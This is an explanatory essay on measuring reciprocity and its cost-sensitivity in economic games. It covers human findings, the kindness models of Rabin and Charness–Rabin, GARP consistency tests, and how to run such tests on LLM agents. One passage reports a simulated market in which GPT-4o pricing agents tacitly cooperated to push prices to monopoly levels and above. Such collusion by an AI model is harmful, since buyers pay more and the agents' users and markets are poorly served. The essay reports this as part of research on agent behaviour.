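# Testing whether cooperating AI agents reward kindness and punish unkindness, and how cost changes their response

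## Reciprocity, its cost, and the games that measure them

Reciprocity, in experimental economics, means giving up some of one's own earnings to benefit a person who has been kind, or to harm a person who has been unkind. Economists have studied it for decades with short games that strangers play for real money. Researchers now run the same games with AI agents, chiefly ones built on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. An LLM agent reads the rules and history of a game and chooses an action. Researchers want to find out whether agents that deal with each other reward kindness and punish unkindness as people do, and whether they do less of both as it costs them more.

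Suppose two agents share 20 points. The first decides the split, keeping 14 and leaving the second with 6. The second may then give up 2 points to remove 6 of the first agent's, which would leave the first with 8 and the second with 4. The two will never meet again. An agent that only maximised its own points would never do this, so an agent that does it has some other motive. It may be retaliating for its small share, acting on a dislike of unequal scores (the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4), or harming any partner it can.

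If deducting the same 6 points now takes a fee of 5, an agent that paid at 2 and refuses at 5 is responding to the cost. An agent that still pays ends with 1 point against its partner's 8. The gap has hardly closed, so a dislike of inequality is a poor explanation for paying. The agent may instead care a great deal about punishing, or it may ignore the cost, for example because it follows a fixed rule of hitting back at anyone who short-changes it. Telling these two explanations apart requires testing a wider range of fees.

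### Rabin's three facts

The economist Matthew Rabin gave the human pattern its standard statement. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, began from three regularities, on which he then built a formal model of fairness:

1. People will sacrifice their own material well-being to help those who are being kind.
2. They will also sacrifice it to punish those who are being unkind.
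3. Both motives affect behaviour more as the sacrifice gets cheaper.

The evidence for the three claims is uneven. For the first, Rabin pointed to experiments in which people could contribute once to a common fund, with little or nothing to gain themselves. They typically gave 40 to 60 percent of the amount that would have been best for the group, and gave less willingly when they thought others were not doing their share. Charness and Rabin (2002) later helped weaken this reading in *Understanding Social Preferences*. Across 29 games with 467 participants, people were mostly just as willing to make a sacrifice to help their partner when nothing had aroused positive feelings towards that partner. Much of what looks like reward may be ordinary generosity, so a test of reward needs a comparison case in which the partner did nothing kind.

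The second fact is better supported. In *Fairness and Retaliation*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) reported an emerging consensus that people are readier to punish harmful behaviour than to reward friendly behaviour. In the studies they reviewed, 40 to 66 percent of subjects made reciprocal choices in one-off encounters, while 20 to 30 percent behaved quite selfishly, so an AI agent that never punishes would be acting as many people do.

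"Cheaper" in the third fact can mean a lower price or a smaller stake. The price of punishing or rewarding is what an agent gives up for each unit by which it lowers or raises the other's payoff. In the opening case, it is a third of a point at first and five sixths after the fee goes up. The stake is the overall size of the payoffs, which can grow while the price stays the same. Rabin worded his third fact in terms of the cost of sacrificing and cited one experiment from 1970 that partially confirmed it. Otherwise he appealed to the intuition that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, while the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million. But refusing costs one ninth of what the other person loses in both cases, so only the stake differs. One of his footnotes comes closer to varying the price. He thought more people would refuse 10 cents out of $10 million than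 10 cents out of a dollar. The person refusing gives up 10 cents either way, but the other person loses far more when the total is $10 million.

Experiments have not supported the claim about stakes, at least within the sums that researchers can afford. Fehr and Gächter cite an experiment in which the amount to divide equalled three months of the subjects' income, and report that high stakes change the results little or not at all. Fehr and Charness (2023), in *Social Preferences*, list studies that found people still gave up money to help or harm others at stakes of up to $10,000. These results don't show how people respond to price, because a person may behave the same way with a dollar at stake as with a thousand and still stop punishing once each unit of harm costs twice as much.

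### Reciprocity and its look-alikes

A player's material payoff is what it receives under the stated rules of the game (points, money, tokens or reward), excluding any feeling about it. Kindness is how much more or less a player gives another than a reference share of what it could have given. For example, if a player splits 20 points and the reference is an even split, leaving the other player 6 is unkind by 4 points and leaving it 13 is kind by 3. The experimenter chooses the reference, and a different choice can turn a kind act into an unkind one.

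Positive reciprocity is giving up material payoff to benefit someone who was kind; negative reciprocity is giving it up to harm someone who was unkind. Four other motives can produce the same moves:

- Unconditional altruism ignores what the partner did. An agent gives 3 of its points to every partner, including the one that has just short-changed it.
- Spite ignores it too, in the other direction. An agent pays 2 points to take 6 from a partner that split the points evenly.
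- Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs, whatever anyone intended. An agent pays 2 to take 6 from a partner whose 14 points came from a coin toss.
- Instrumental reciprocity is rewarding or punishing because it is expected to raise one's own later payoff. An agent punishes in the first of ten rounds to get a better split in the second, and lets the same offence pass in the tenth.

Intrinsic reciprocity, unlike the last of these, means rewarding or punishing when no later gain can follow. In *Strong reciprocity, human cooperation, and the enforcement of social norms*, Fehr, Fischbacher and Gächter (2002) call the tendency to cooperate if treated fairly and to punish those who do not cooperate "strong reciprocity". It interests economists because even far-sighted self-interest does not explain it.

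Calling a response "in proportion" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the response grows with the offence, so that an agent takes 2 points from a partner who kept slightly too much and 8 from one who kept nearly everything. It can also mean that the response shrinks as its price rises, which is cost-sensitivity. Rabin had cost in mind when he wrote, about farmers who leave vegetables by the road beside a cash box, that people give in to temptation "in proportion to the profitability of doing so". An agent can have either property without the other. If it always takes back exactly what it lost, whatever the fee, its response grows with the offence but is not cost-sensitive. An agent that punishes all offenders equally when the fee is low and none when it is high is cost-sensitive, but its response does not depend on the size of the offence.

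### The games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum between itself and a recipient who cannot respond. Human dictators give away about 20 percent on average, according to Fehr and Charness. Giving costs the dictator part of the sum, but it isn't a response to anything the recipient did, so the game is a useful baseline for measuring reciprocity. If an agent gives strangers 2 points out of 10 but gives 4 to a partner who has been kind, the extra 2 points are its reward for the kindness.

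In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. People often reject despite this cost. Fehr and Gächter report that responders reject offers below 30 percent of the sum with very high probability. However, meaner offers also cost less to reject. Rejecting 1 point out of 10 costs the responder 1 point and the proposer 9, while rejecting 4 out of 10 costs the responder 4 and the proposer 6. A responder that rejects low offers more often than high ones may therefore be responding to unkindness, to cost, or to both.

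The trust game tests whether people reward kindness. The first player sends any part of its money to the second, the experimenter multiplies the amount (often by three), and the second player returns as much as it likes. Each point returned costs the second player one point. Fehr and Gächter note that people frequently return more when they have received more, although a second player who simply disliked ending up far ahead would do the same.

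In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Rabin's version multiplies every payoff by a positive scale factor. When the factor is 1, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If the players move in turn, the second sees what the first did. After cooperation, the second player can get 6 by defecting or 4 by cooperating, so cooperating is a reward that costs it 2 and gives the first player 4. After defection, defecting in return costs the second player nothing. A selfish player would also defect, so the game cannot reveal negative reciprocity.

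The public goods game with punishment fixes this by adding a form of retaliation that has its own fee, whereas withholding a contribution is free. In Fehr and Gächter's version, each of four players starts with 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four keep their tokens, each ends with 20. If all contribute everything, each ends with 32, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. The players then see what the others gave and may pay to reduce each other's income. In the paper's example, a player pays 1 token to remove 3 from another player, or 2 to remove 6.

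People played the game in two forms. In one, the same four players stayed together for ten periods. In the other, groups changed in each of six periods so that nobody met anyone twice and punishing could bring no later reward. The further a player's contribution fell below the average of the others, the more income the others took away, and the pattern was almost the same in both forms. So people punish larger shortfalls more, even when they will not meet the offender again. The comparison is between offences of different sizes, not different prices of punishing, so it doesn't show whether people punish less when punishing costs them more.

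The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker to the dictator game. The first player divides money with a passive second player, and the onlooker, who has lost nothing, can spend some of its own endowment to reduce the first player's payoff. People do spend money on this, so a wish to get even for a personal loss cannot be the only motive for punishment.

### How an agent plays

An LLM agent plays the game entirely through text. The experimenter writes out the rules and payoffs, adds a record of any earlier rounds, and asks for a decision in a machine-readable form. A program collects the answers, calculates the payoffs, and adds them to the record for the next round. The record is the agent's only memory of the game, so starting a fresh conversation creates a first encounter, which is hard to arrange with people.

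In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) put seven agents at a time through 15 rounds of a public goods game, using models that newer ones have since replaced. In each round an agent first chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the first group got 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. The prompt gave the rules, the agent's own last five rounds, and anonymous data on everybody's choices and payoffs, and asked for a decision with a justification. It named no goal, which matters because an agent told to earn as much as possible is partly being tested on whether it follows instructions. The researchers also shuffled the players' labels every round, so no agent could track which individual had punished it.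 The same seven stayed together, though, so an agent could still punish to raise later contributions. A token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from another player, while a token spent on reward added only 1. Changing a player's payoff by a given amount therefore cost a third as much through punishment as through reward, so a simple count of the two would not compare them on equal terms.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can make a different choice when asked the same question again. Experimenters therefore ask many times and report how often each choice comes up. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu describe 50 sessions in which GPT-4o faced 18 scenarios: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. The model played both roles and stated in advance what it would do after each move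 the other player might make, which economists call the strategy method. This method shows how the model would respond to kind or unkind acts even when those acts are rare.

Wording and format are also part of the test. In an early study of GPT-4, *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, Leng and Yuan (2023) gave the model no worked examples, had it reason step by step, and then had it fill in an answer template. They found strong retaliation and weaker positive reciprocity than in people. The result is now of historical interest, but later studies still have to decide whether to give examples, ask for step-by-step reasoning, and use a template.

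A reward-trained agent instead learns by playing the game, often many thousands of times, and need not read any rules. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned a higher payoff. It experiences the cost of punishing as reward lost in training, whereas an LLM agent reads that cost as a number in a sentence. If a reward-trained agent gives up reward to punish, the first explanation to check is that punishing made its partners behave better during training, so that it regained the reward it had lost. The habit could then persist in a last round, where no gain can follow, and would look intrinsic there despite its instrumental origin. To see how either kind of agent responds to a given act, the experimenter can pair it with a scripted partner, a co-player that follows a fixed rule, so that every agent meets the same kindness and the same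 unkindness.

When an agent trades or allocates resources for someone, the stakes are that person's money rather than points in a game. Chen and colleagues list advising traders and allocating resources among the uses of language models. They also recall the 2010 stock market "flash crash", which arose from many trading programs reacting quickly to one another, though none was designed to cause it. An agent that pays to punish a supplier's agent spends its user's money. If it never punishes, other agents can short-change its user at no risk, but two agents that punish at any price could use up both users' funds over a small slight.

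More reciprocity between agents can also harm others. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated market in which two agents repeatedly set prices, under a prompt that told them not to undermine profits. The standard GPT-4o agents cooperated without communicating, and their prices gradually rose to the monopoly level and at times above it. Each seller left the other more profit than a competitor would have, while buyers paid higher prices.

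## The view that choices at different prices are enough

Economists infer how much people value something from how much of it they buy as its price changes. This approach, called revealed preference, applies to reciprocity with little adjustment. If an agent pays to harm a partner that short-changed it, and buys less harm as the price rises, an experimenter can measure how the agent trades its own points against its partner's without settling whether the agent is angry, or whether it can be. A firm that lets an agent spend its money mainly needs to know how much the agent will spend on retaliation at a given price, and a stable trade-off is enough to predict that, whatever causes it.

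The claim that people trade off punishment against its cost could also turn out to be false. *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* (Anderson and Putterman, 2003) gives two accounts of why people pay to punish strangers they will never meet again. The first is that anger takes over and people punish without weighing the consequences. The second is that the wish to punish is a taste like any other, so people buy less punishment when it costs more. Raising the price should show which account is right.

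### Price, stake and elasticity

If an agent can give up 1 point to take 4 from another agent, the price of punishing is 0.25. Multiplying every payoff in the game by ten raises the stake but leaves the price at 0.25, so a test that only scales up the payoffs can't detect a response to price. The experimenter needs at least two prices at each of two stakes.

In the ultimatum game, a lower offer is both more unkind and cheaper to reject. To change only the price, an experimenter can hold the offer at 20 out of 100 and let a responder that rejects it keep 10. Rejecting then costs the responder 10 instead of 20 and still takes 80 from the proposer, so the price per unit removed halves from 0.25 to 0.125 while the offer stays as unkind as before.

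Suppose an agent spends 1 point to remove 4 when the price is 0.25, and 1.5 points to remove 3 when the price is 0.5. Its elasticity is roughly the percentage by which damage changes when the price rises by 1 percent. For a change as large as a doubling, economists use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(3 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(0.5 ÷ 0.25) = −0.29 ÷ 0.69 ≈ −0.42

When the price doubled, the damage fell by a quarter, so spending rose by half. Spending rises with price whenever the elasticity of damage is between 0 and −1. A researcher who recorded only the points spent would conclude that the agent punishes more when punishment is more expensive, but would conclude that it punishes less if they recorded only the damage. Cost-sensitivity is about the damage, but a study should report both.

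### What people do as punishment gets dearer

Anderson and Putterman tested their two accounts on 216 subjects in groups of three. Each subject started each round with 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar paid into a group account returned $0.60 to each member. After seeing what the other two had paid in, a subject could remove money from either of them, at a price the computer drew at random and showed only to that subject. Prices ran from nothing to $1.20 for each dollar removed. Everyone played five rounds at five prices and never met the same person twice, so punishing someone could not raise a subject's later earnings.

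| Price per dollar removed | Average damage to each other member | Average spending (price × damage) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| $0.10 | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| $0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| $1.20 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

People bought less damage at higher prices but spent more on it, as in the worked example. The elasticity between the lowest and highest of these prices is about −0.5, which is a rough figure because different subjects faced the two ends of the range. Damage still fell as the price rose after the researchers controlled for how little the target had contributed. For a target who was $2 short of the others' average, raising the price from $0.40 to $0.90 halved the expected punishment.

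The subjects still aimed at low contributors in the rounds where punishment was free. A target 4 dollars short could expect to lose 4.58 dollars to each punisher, compared with 3.26 dollars for a target 2 dollars short. A purely selfish player has no reason to care whom it harms at a price of zero, so its choices should show no pattern. A test of AI agents should also include a price of zero, to show whom an agent chooses to harm when punishment is free.

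Carpenter (2006), in *The demand for punishment*, used a wider range of prices (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4). His 72 students played 15 rounds in groups of four that he reshuffled every round. The price rose every three rounds in half the sessions and fell in the other half. Each player could see and punish only one other member, so nobody was tempted to leave the punishing to somebody else. Punishment stopped completely when the price reached 4 at the end of the rising sessions.

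Across all of Carpenter's student subjects, the price elasticity of punishment was −1.22. It shrank to −0.79 once he accounted for how much the target and the punisher had each contributed, because part of the apparent response to price was a response to how bad the offence was. Without that correction, the students would seem to cut their punishment proportionally more than the price rose, but they actually cut it proportionally less.

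The students also differed widely from one another. About a third never punished. The elasticity was −1.03 for those who contributed little themselves but punished others for doing the same. For those who contributed a lot and punished people who did not, it was −0.34, and the effect of price was not statistically significant. Carpenter thinks this last group follows a norm with little regard for the price. An AI agent that hardly responds to price would therefore resemble some people.

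Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, fixed what the punisher paid per point and varied what the target lost. Each point removed 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of the target's earnings, so the price of removing one unit was 1, 0.5, 0.33 or 0.25. They report that punishment again followed the law of demand. Over ten rounds, contributions fell when a point removed 1 unit, stayed roughly level when it removed 2, and rose when it removed 3 or 4. The design is less suited to measuring a taste for punishment because the same four people stayed together throughout. Cheaper punishment was also a better investment in the others' future contributions, and it is hard to separate that motive from a taste for punishment.

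In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied both the punisher's cost and the target's loss. Punishment depended strongly on the price, which is the ratio of that cost to that loss.

The evidence on very high stakes is less settled. Most of the experiments in the first section found that raising the stakes changed little, but Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) found that responders in villages in northeast India became less likely to reject low offers as the sum grew. In their experiment, which Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) describe in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, 916 people played ultimatum games over sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The instructions encouraged low offers so that there would be enough of them to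 study at every stake.

Rejecting an offer of a fifth of the total has a price of 0.25 at both ends of that range, but the responder gives up 4 rupees at the low end and 4,000 at the high end. The change is therefore an effect of stake that no measurement of price would have predicted. The effect may not hold everywhere, and Polachek and colleagues repeat a 2019 review's warning that the Indian sample was fairly small for conclusions about stakes. They tested ten language models only as proposers, so their results don't show whether a model rejects less when more is at stake.

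### Giving at different prices, and the test of consistency

An experiment can vary the price of kindness as well as the price of punishment. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller asked people to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous person, and changed what a token was worth to each of them from one decision to the next. If a token was worth 1 point when kept and 2 when given away, each point the other person received cost the giver half a point. If those values were reversed, each point cost the giver 2.

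Andreoni and Miller tested whether a single ranking of outcomes could explain all of each person's choices. They used the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. If an agent picks outcome X when it could have had Y, GARP forbids it to pick Y on another occasion when it could have had X with something left over. The rule also covers longer chains. If the agent picks X over Y and Y over Z, it may not pick Z when it could have had X with something left over.

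Two decisions are enough to break the rule. An agent has 100 tokens each time:

- **Giving is cheap.** A token is worth 1 kept or 2 given. The agent keeps 90 tokens and gives 10, so it ends with 90 points and its partner with 20.
- **Giving is dear.** A token is worth 2 kept or 1 given. The agent keeps 10 tokens and gives 90, so it ends with 20 points and its partner with 90.

In the second decision, the agent could have reproduced the first outcome by keeping 45 tokens and giving 20, leaving 35 tokens that could have made both players better off. In the first decision, it could also have reproduced the second outcome with 65 tokens. It turned down each outcome in favour of the other, so no stable ranking in which more is better can explain both choices.

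Alongside the verdict, researchers usually report a score called the critical cost efficiency index. It is the share of each budget that is left when the budgets are shrunk just enough to remove the contradictions. An agent that never contradicts itself scores 1. The score here is 0.65, because each rejected outcome cost 65 percent of the budget. Roughly nine in ten of Andreoni and Miller's subjects never broke GARP, so most people's generosity responded to price in an orderly way.

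A test like this can detect an inconsistent agent only if the budgets cross, meaning that each allows some outcomes the other does not. If the experimenter changes only the stake, the larger budget allows everything the smaller one does, so an agent that uses all its tokens passes the test whatever it chooses.

The people who received Andreoni and Miller's tokens had done nothing beforehand, so the test measured generosity. To measure reciprocity, an experimenter can repeat the same budgets after a kind act and after an unkind one, then compare the two sets of choices. Each set needs its own consistency check. An agent that gives generously to a kind partner and nothing to an unkind one is responding to how each partner acted, and pooling the choices could make that look like a contradiction. In a test of punishment, the agent divides its budget between points for itself and damage to its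 partner.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the test to GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. GPT-3.5 made 25 decisions at random prices in each of four areas, one of which was sharing money with a stranger, and the researchers ran each set 100 times. It scored higher than the 347 people in a parallel experiment. But its score dropped significantly when the researchers stated prices as the number of points one unit cost, instead of the number of units one point would buy. The options were identical, so a model weighing outcomes should have chosen the same way.

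Later work has found similar weak spots. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews several studies, including one from 2025 in which giving models a role such as "economist" substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. He also notes that the tests on GPT-3.5 involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and that much harder tests of a language model require few resources. He mainly proposes using such scores in training, by penalising a model for the distance between its score and 1. If developers do this, a high score will show that the training worked, but it will be little evidence of how much the model values a partner's payoff, since, as Andrews stresses, an agent can pursue a terrible goal with perfect consistency.

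### Putting a number on reciprocity

GARP tests whether some trade-off exists. To measure it, researchers write down a formula and find the numbers that fit the choices best. Charness and Rabin proposed the best-known formula alongside their 29 games. For a player B who responds to a player A, it is:

U = (1 − w) × B's payoff + w × A's payoff, where w = ρr + σs + θq

U is how much B values an outcome, and w is the weight B puts on A's payoff. The term r is 1 if B has more than A, s is 1 if B has less, and each is otherwise 0. The basic weight is therefore ρ when B is ahead and σ when B is behind. The last term represents reciprocity. If A has misbehaved, q is −1 and the weight falls by θ; otherwise q is 0. When w is negative, B is willing to give up some of its own payoff to reduce A's.

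The weight w sets the highest price B will pay. Punishing is worthwhile only if the price is below −w ÷ (1 − w). In the 14–6 split that opened the first section, B could pay 2 points to remove 6, a price of one third, so B punishes only if w is below −0.5. An experimenter can estimate w by raising the price until B stops punishing.

Suppose B pays up to 0.1 to punish A when a coin toss produced the 14–6 split, and up to one third when A chose it. Then w is −0.11 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. Since A did nothing wrong in the first case, −0.11 is σ. The difference between the two values, 0.39, is θ, the part of the punishment that responds to A's behaviour.

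The formula can't explain everything people do. It predicts that a B who is behind will always pay less than a dollar to remove a dollar, however negative w is. But Anderson and Putterman's subjects punished in 23 of 144 decisions when removing a dollar cost $1.20. In 17 of those 23, the target had contributed no more than the punisher and so was earning at least as much. Punishing therefore widened the gap or created one, which a dislike of inequality doesn't explain either. These punishments may be mistakes, or they may come from the anger described in the first account.

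Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk extended the formula in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (2019). They replaced the single reciprocity term with two, one for after a kind act and one for after an unkind act, so that positive and negative reciprocity can differ in strength. Their subjects made many choices between two ways of dividing money, and the cost of helping or harming the other person varied across choices. In some choices, the other person had done nothing, and these identify the basic weights for being ahead and behind. In others, the other person had first turned down an alternative that would have been worse for the subject (a kind act) or better (an unkind one). The shift in the subject's choices after these acts identifies the two reciprocity terms.

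People don't choose the same way every time, so the model treats a better option as more likely rather than certain:

probability of punishing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ × gain))

The gain is how much U rises if the player punishes, and λ measures how closely the player's choices follow U. In the 14–6 example, a weight of −0.6 makes the gain 0.4, and if λ is 1, the player punishes about 60 percent of the time. A computer searches for the weights and the λ that make the observed choices most probable.

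Researchers can also use a computer to sort people into a few types with different weights, estimating the types and their sizes together. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025) point out in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* that sorting people by one or two answers is less reliable, because a single mistake can put someone in the wrong group.

The same method works for LLM agents, which can answer thousands of such questions. Their λ should be interpreted with care because it depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. For both agents and people, weights estimated from small sums may be a poor guide to behavior with large ones. If every payoff in the example is ten times larger, the gain rises to 4 and the predicted rate of punishment increases from 60 to 98 percent. The Indian responders, however, rejected less as the stakes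 rose.

### What a lawful response leaves open

An agent can pass these tests while ignoring the price. Suppose it always spends 2 points on punishing a partner that short-changes it. It removes 8 points when the price is 0.25, 4 when the price is 0.5 and 2 when the price is 1. Damage falls as the price rises, with an elasticity of exactly −1, even though the agent spends the same amount each time. Testing for GARP has the same weakness, because an agent that always gives away half its tokens, whatever they are worth, scores a perfect 1.

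Asking for the decision in two ways exposes this kind of habit. In half the trials the agent states how many points it will spend, and in the other half how many it will remove from its partner. If it answers "2" to both when removing a point costs 0.25 points, it removes 8 points in one case and 2 in the other, so it has no stable trade-off between its own points and its partner's. Anderson and Putterman's subjects, who entered the damage they wanted, asked for less as the price rose but still spent more, so neither a fixed amount of damage nor a fixed budget explains their average behaviour.

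Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from text that includes a lot of economics, and a model could reproduce the human pattern because that is how such experiments usually turn out. A defender of revealed preference can fairly answer that people also learn habits of retaliation from others, and that an agent gives up as much money whether its trade-off is copied or original. This answer is good as long as the trade-off holds. But a pattern copied from public goods games may not appear when the agent is negotiating a delivery date, and testing more prices within the same game won't reveal that. The experimenter has to change the setting and check whether the elasticity persists.

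A trade-off can hold everywhere without being reciprocity. When Anderson and Putterman sorted their subjects into three types, 22 percent fell into a group that punished heavily and, unless punishment was free, largely ignored how much the target had contributed. These people still bought less punishment when the price went up, so they had an orderly demand for harming others, which is closer to spite. To identify reciprocity, an experimenter has to vary what the partner did as well as the price. In the worked example, the comparison with a coin toss separated θ from σ, and adding more prices could not have separated them.

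## The view that kindness depends on intentions

Suppose a partner with 10 points offers an agent 2 and keeps 8. The offer looks mean if the partner could have offered 5, but generous if its only other choice was to offer nothing. An experiment that varies only the payoffs from the partner's choice cannot distinguish these cases, so if kindness depends on intentions, it would not capture what agents reciprocate. The experimenter also has to vary what else the partner could have done and what the partner believed would follow from its choice. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) called the role of intentions the most controversial question in modelling fairness.

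"Intention" has a narrow meaning here. Rabin infers a player's motives from which of its available options it picks, so an option it turned down can matter as much as the one it took. His formula applies to any partner that had a choice and some expectation of what the other player would do, whether or not it has feelings.

### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin scores how kind one player is to another by holding fixed what the first player expects the other to do, then looking at every payoff the first player could give the other in that case.

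1. Find the highest payoff it could give, and the lowest. For the lowest, ignore wasteful options, meaning those that another option would improve on for one player without hurting either.
2. Take the midpoint of the two. This is the "equitable payoff", Rabin's version of the reference share.
3. Subtract the equitable payoff from what the player actually gives.
4. Divide by the whole range of payoffs it could have given, this time including the wasteful options.

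kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

A dictator who gives away 6 of 20 points scores (6 − 10) ÷ 20, or −0.2. The score can't go above ½ or below −1. It falls below −½ only when a player does something wasteful, such as hurting itself to hurt the other.

Each player then maximises:

U = own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

The multiplier is positive if the partner has been kind and negative if the partner has been unkind, so the player gains by treating the partner the same way. The 1 inside the brackets lowers the welfare of anyone who has been treated badly, even after they take revenge. Rabin points out that behaviour would be the same without the 1, so no test based on choices can detect it.

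A player's payoff depends on what its partner does, but its view of the partner's kindness also depends on what the partner thought the player would do. *Modelling Kindness* (2018) gives Rabin's definition, under which a choice is kind or unkind given the chooser's beliefs about the other players' strategies. Rabin illustrates this with two people who want to spend the evening together. Ann prefers the opera and Bob prefers boxing. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2X and the other gets X, where X sets the size of the stake. If they end up apart, both get nothing.

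Suppose Ann expects Bob to go to the boxing.

- **Bob thinks Ann is going to the boxing too.** His choice is the best one for both of them, so it is neither generous nor mean and scores 0. Ann gets X by joining him and nothing by staying away, so she joins him.
- **Bob thinks Ann is going to the opera.** He is now giving up his own evening to spoil hers, which scores −1. If Ann goes to the boxing, her utility is X − 1. If she goes to the opera, it is 0. Whenever X is below 1 she goes to the opera, at a cost to herself, to spoil Bob's evening in return.

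Bob does the same thing in both cases, and the material payoffs are identical. Rabin shows that changing the payoffs alone could not produce both results, because Ann would have to prefer boxing to opera and opera to boxing in the same situation.

### The prisoner's dilemma worked through

In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 4X if both cooperate and X if both defect, where X is the scale factor. If only one defects, the defector gets 6X and the other player gets 0.

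Suppose both players expect cooperation. A player whose partner cooperates can give it 4X by cooperating or 0 by defecting. Neither option is wasteful, so the equitable payoff is the midpoint, 2X. The player's kindness is (4X − 2X) ÷ 4X = ½ if it cooperates and −½ if it defects. The partner is cooperating, so its kindness is also ½.

- Cooperating is worth 4X + ½ × (1 + ½) = 4X + 0.75.
- Defecting is worth 6X + ½ × (1 − ½) = 6X + 0.25.

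Defecting earns 2X more in material terms and loses 0.5 in fairness. Cooperation therefore survives only while X is at most ¼.

Now suppose both players expect defection. A player can give a defecting partner 6X by cooperating or X by defecting, so the equitable payoff is 3.5X and defecting scores −½. Defecting back is worth X − 0.25, while cooperating is worth −0.75. Mutual defection is therefore stable at every stake, because defecting serves both a player's self-interest and its wish to retaliate. At low stakes the game has two stable outcomes, one friendly and one hostile, and the players' expectations, not the payoffs, determine which one they reach. Two copies of one AI agent could therefore cooperate throughout one experiment and defect throughout another without any difference in their preferences.

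Cooperating with cooperators and defecting against defectors also rules out unconditional altruism. An agent that helps a cooperator gives up 2X and the partner gains 4X, so the agent gives up 0.5 for each unit the partner gains. An agent that helps a defector gives up X and the partner gains 5X, or 0.2 per unit. An altruist who ignored the partner's conduct and was willing to give up 0.5 per unit would also give up 0.2. This agent helps only the cooperator, so its response must depend on what the partner did.

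Rabin's last change to the game forces the partner to cooperate. Its kindness is then 0 because it has no other option. A player therefore compares only the payoffs, 4X for cooperating and 6X for defecting, and defects whatever the stake. The partner's move and the possible payoffs after it are the same as before. This variant is easy to run on an AI agent because the experimenter needs to change only one rule.

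### Why cost matters in the model, and which cost

A player raises its own kindness score by exactly 1 when it switches from the worst it can do to a partner to the best, however large the payoffs are. The most it can gain in fairness is therefore the size of its partner's kindness score. It will give up at most ½ a unit of payoff to reward a partner and at most 1 unit to punish one. Material payoffs have no such limit, so once the stakes are large enough, the player acts in its own material interest. This is how the model produces Rabin's third fact, the response to cost.

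Rabin never says what unit X is measured in, which is why he calls his results qualitative. An experimenter therefore can't set X to ¼ of a dollar, or of a point, and expect cooperation to stop there.

The ceiling applies to the total sacrifice, not to the price, which is the sacrifice per point removed. Suppose an agent can give up 0.4 units to do the worst possible thing to its partner. The formula gives the same answer whether that removes 2 points or 20, because either amount is the most harm the agent can do and so gets the same score. Egas and Riedl's finding that punishment depends strongly on price counts against this part of the model. The Indian villagers responded to stakes as Rabin predicted, but people in most other experiments did not.

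Dividing by the full range also has the odd effect that an option the partner never uses can make its cooperation count as less kind. Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma had an extra option that would hurt both players and leave the other player with −12X. Even though the partner never uses it, the range of payoffs it could have given grows from 4X to 16X, so its kindness in cooperating drops from ½ to ⅛. The highest stake at which cooperation survives falls from ¼ to 1⁄16.

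### Two revisions and a rival

Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger (2004) extended the theory to games in which players move in turn and revise their beliefs as they go. They also measured kindness in money, without dividing by the range, and gave each person a weight, Y, for how much reciprocity matters to them. In their version a player will help a kind partner as long as:

price of helping ≤ Y × partner's kindness

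In this formula, the response depends on the price itself. Suppose X is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the partner moves first and cooperates. If the partner expected cooperation in return, it was giving the second player 4 when it could have left that player with 1 by defecting (assuming the second player would then have defected too). The midpoint is 2.5, so the partner's kindness is 1.5. If the partner expected the second player to defect, it was knowingly giving 6. The midpoint is then 3.5, and the partner's kindness is 2.5. Cooperating in return has a price of 0.5. A second player with a Y of 0.25 accepts a price of at most 0.375 in the first case and 0.625 in the second, so it cooperates only if it thinks the partner expected it to defect.

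Measuring kindness in money makes the model err in the other direction on stakes. If every payoff is ten times larger, so is the partner's kindness, and the highest price the second player will accept rises with it. Reciprocity should then become much stronger at high stakes, but the experiments don't show this.

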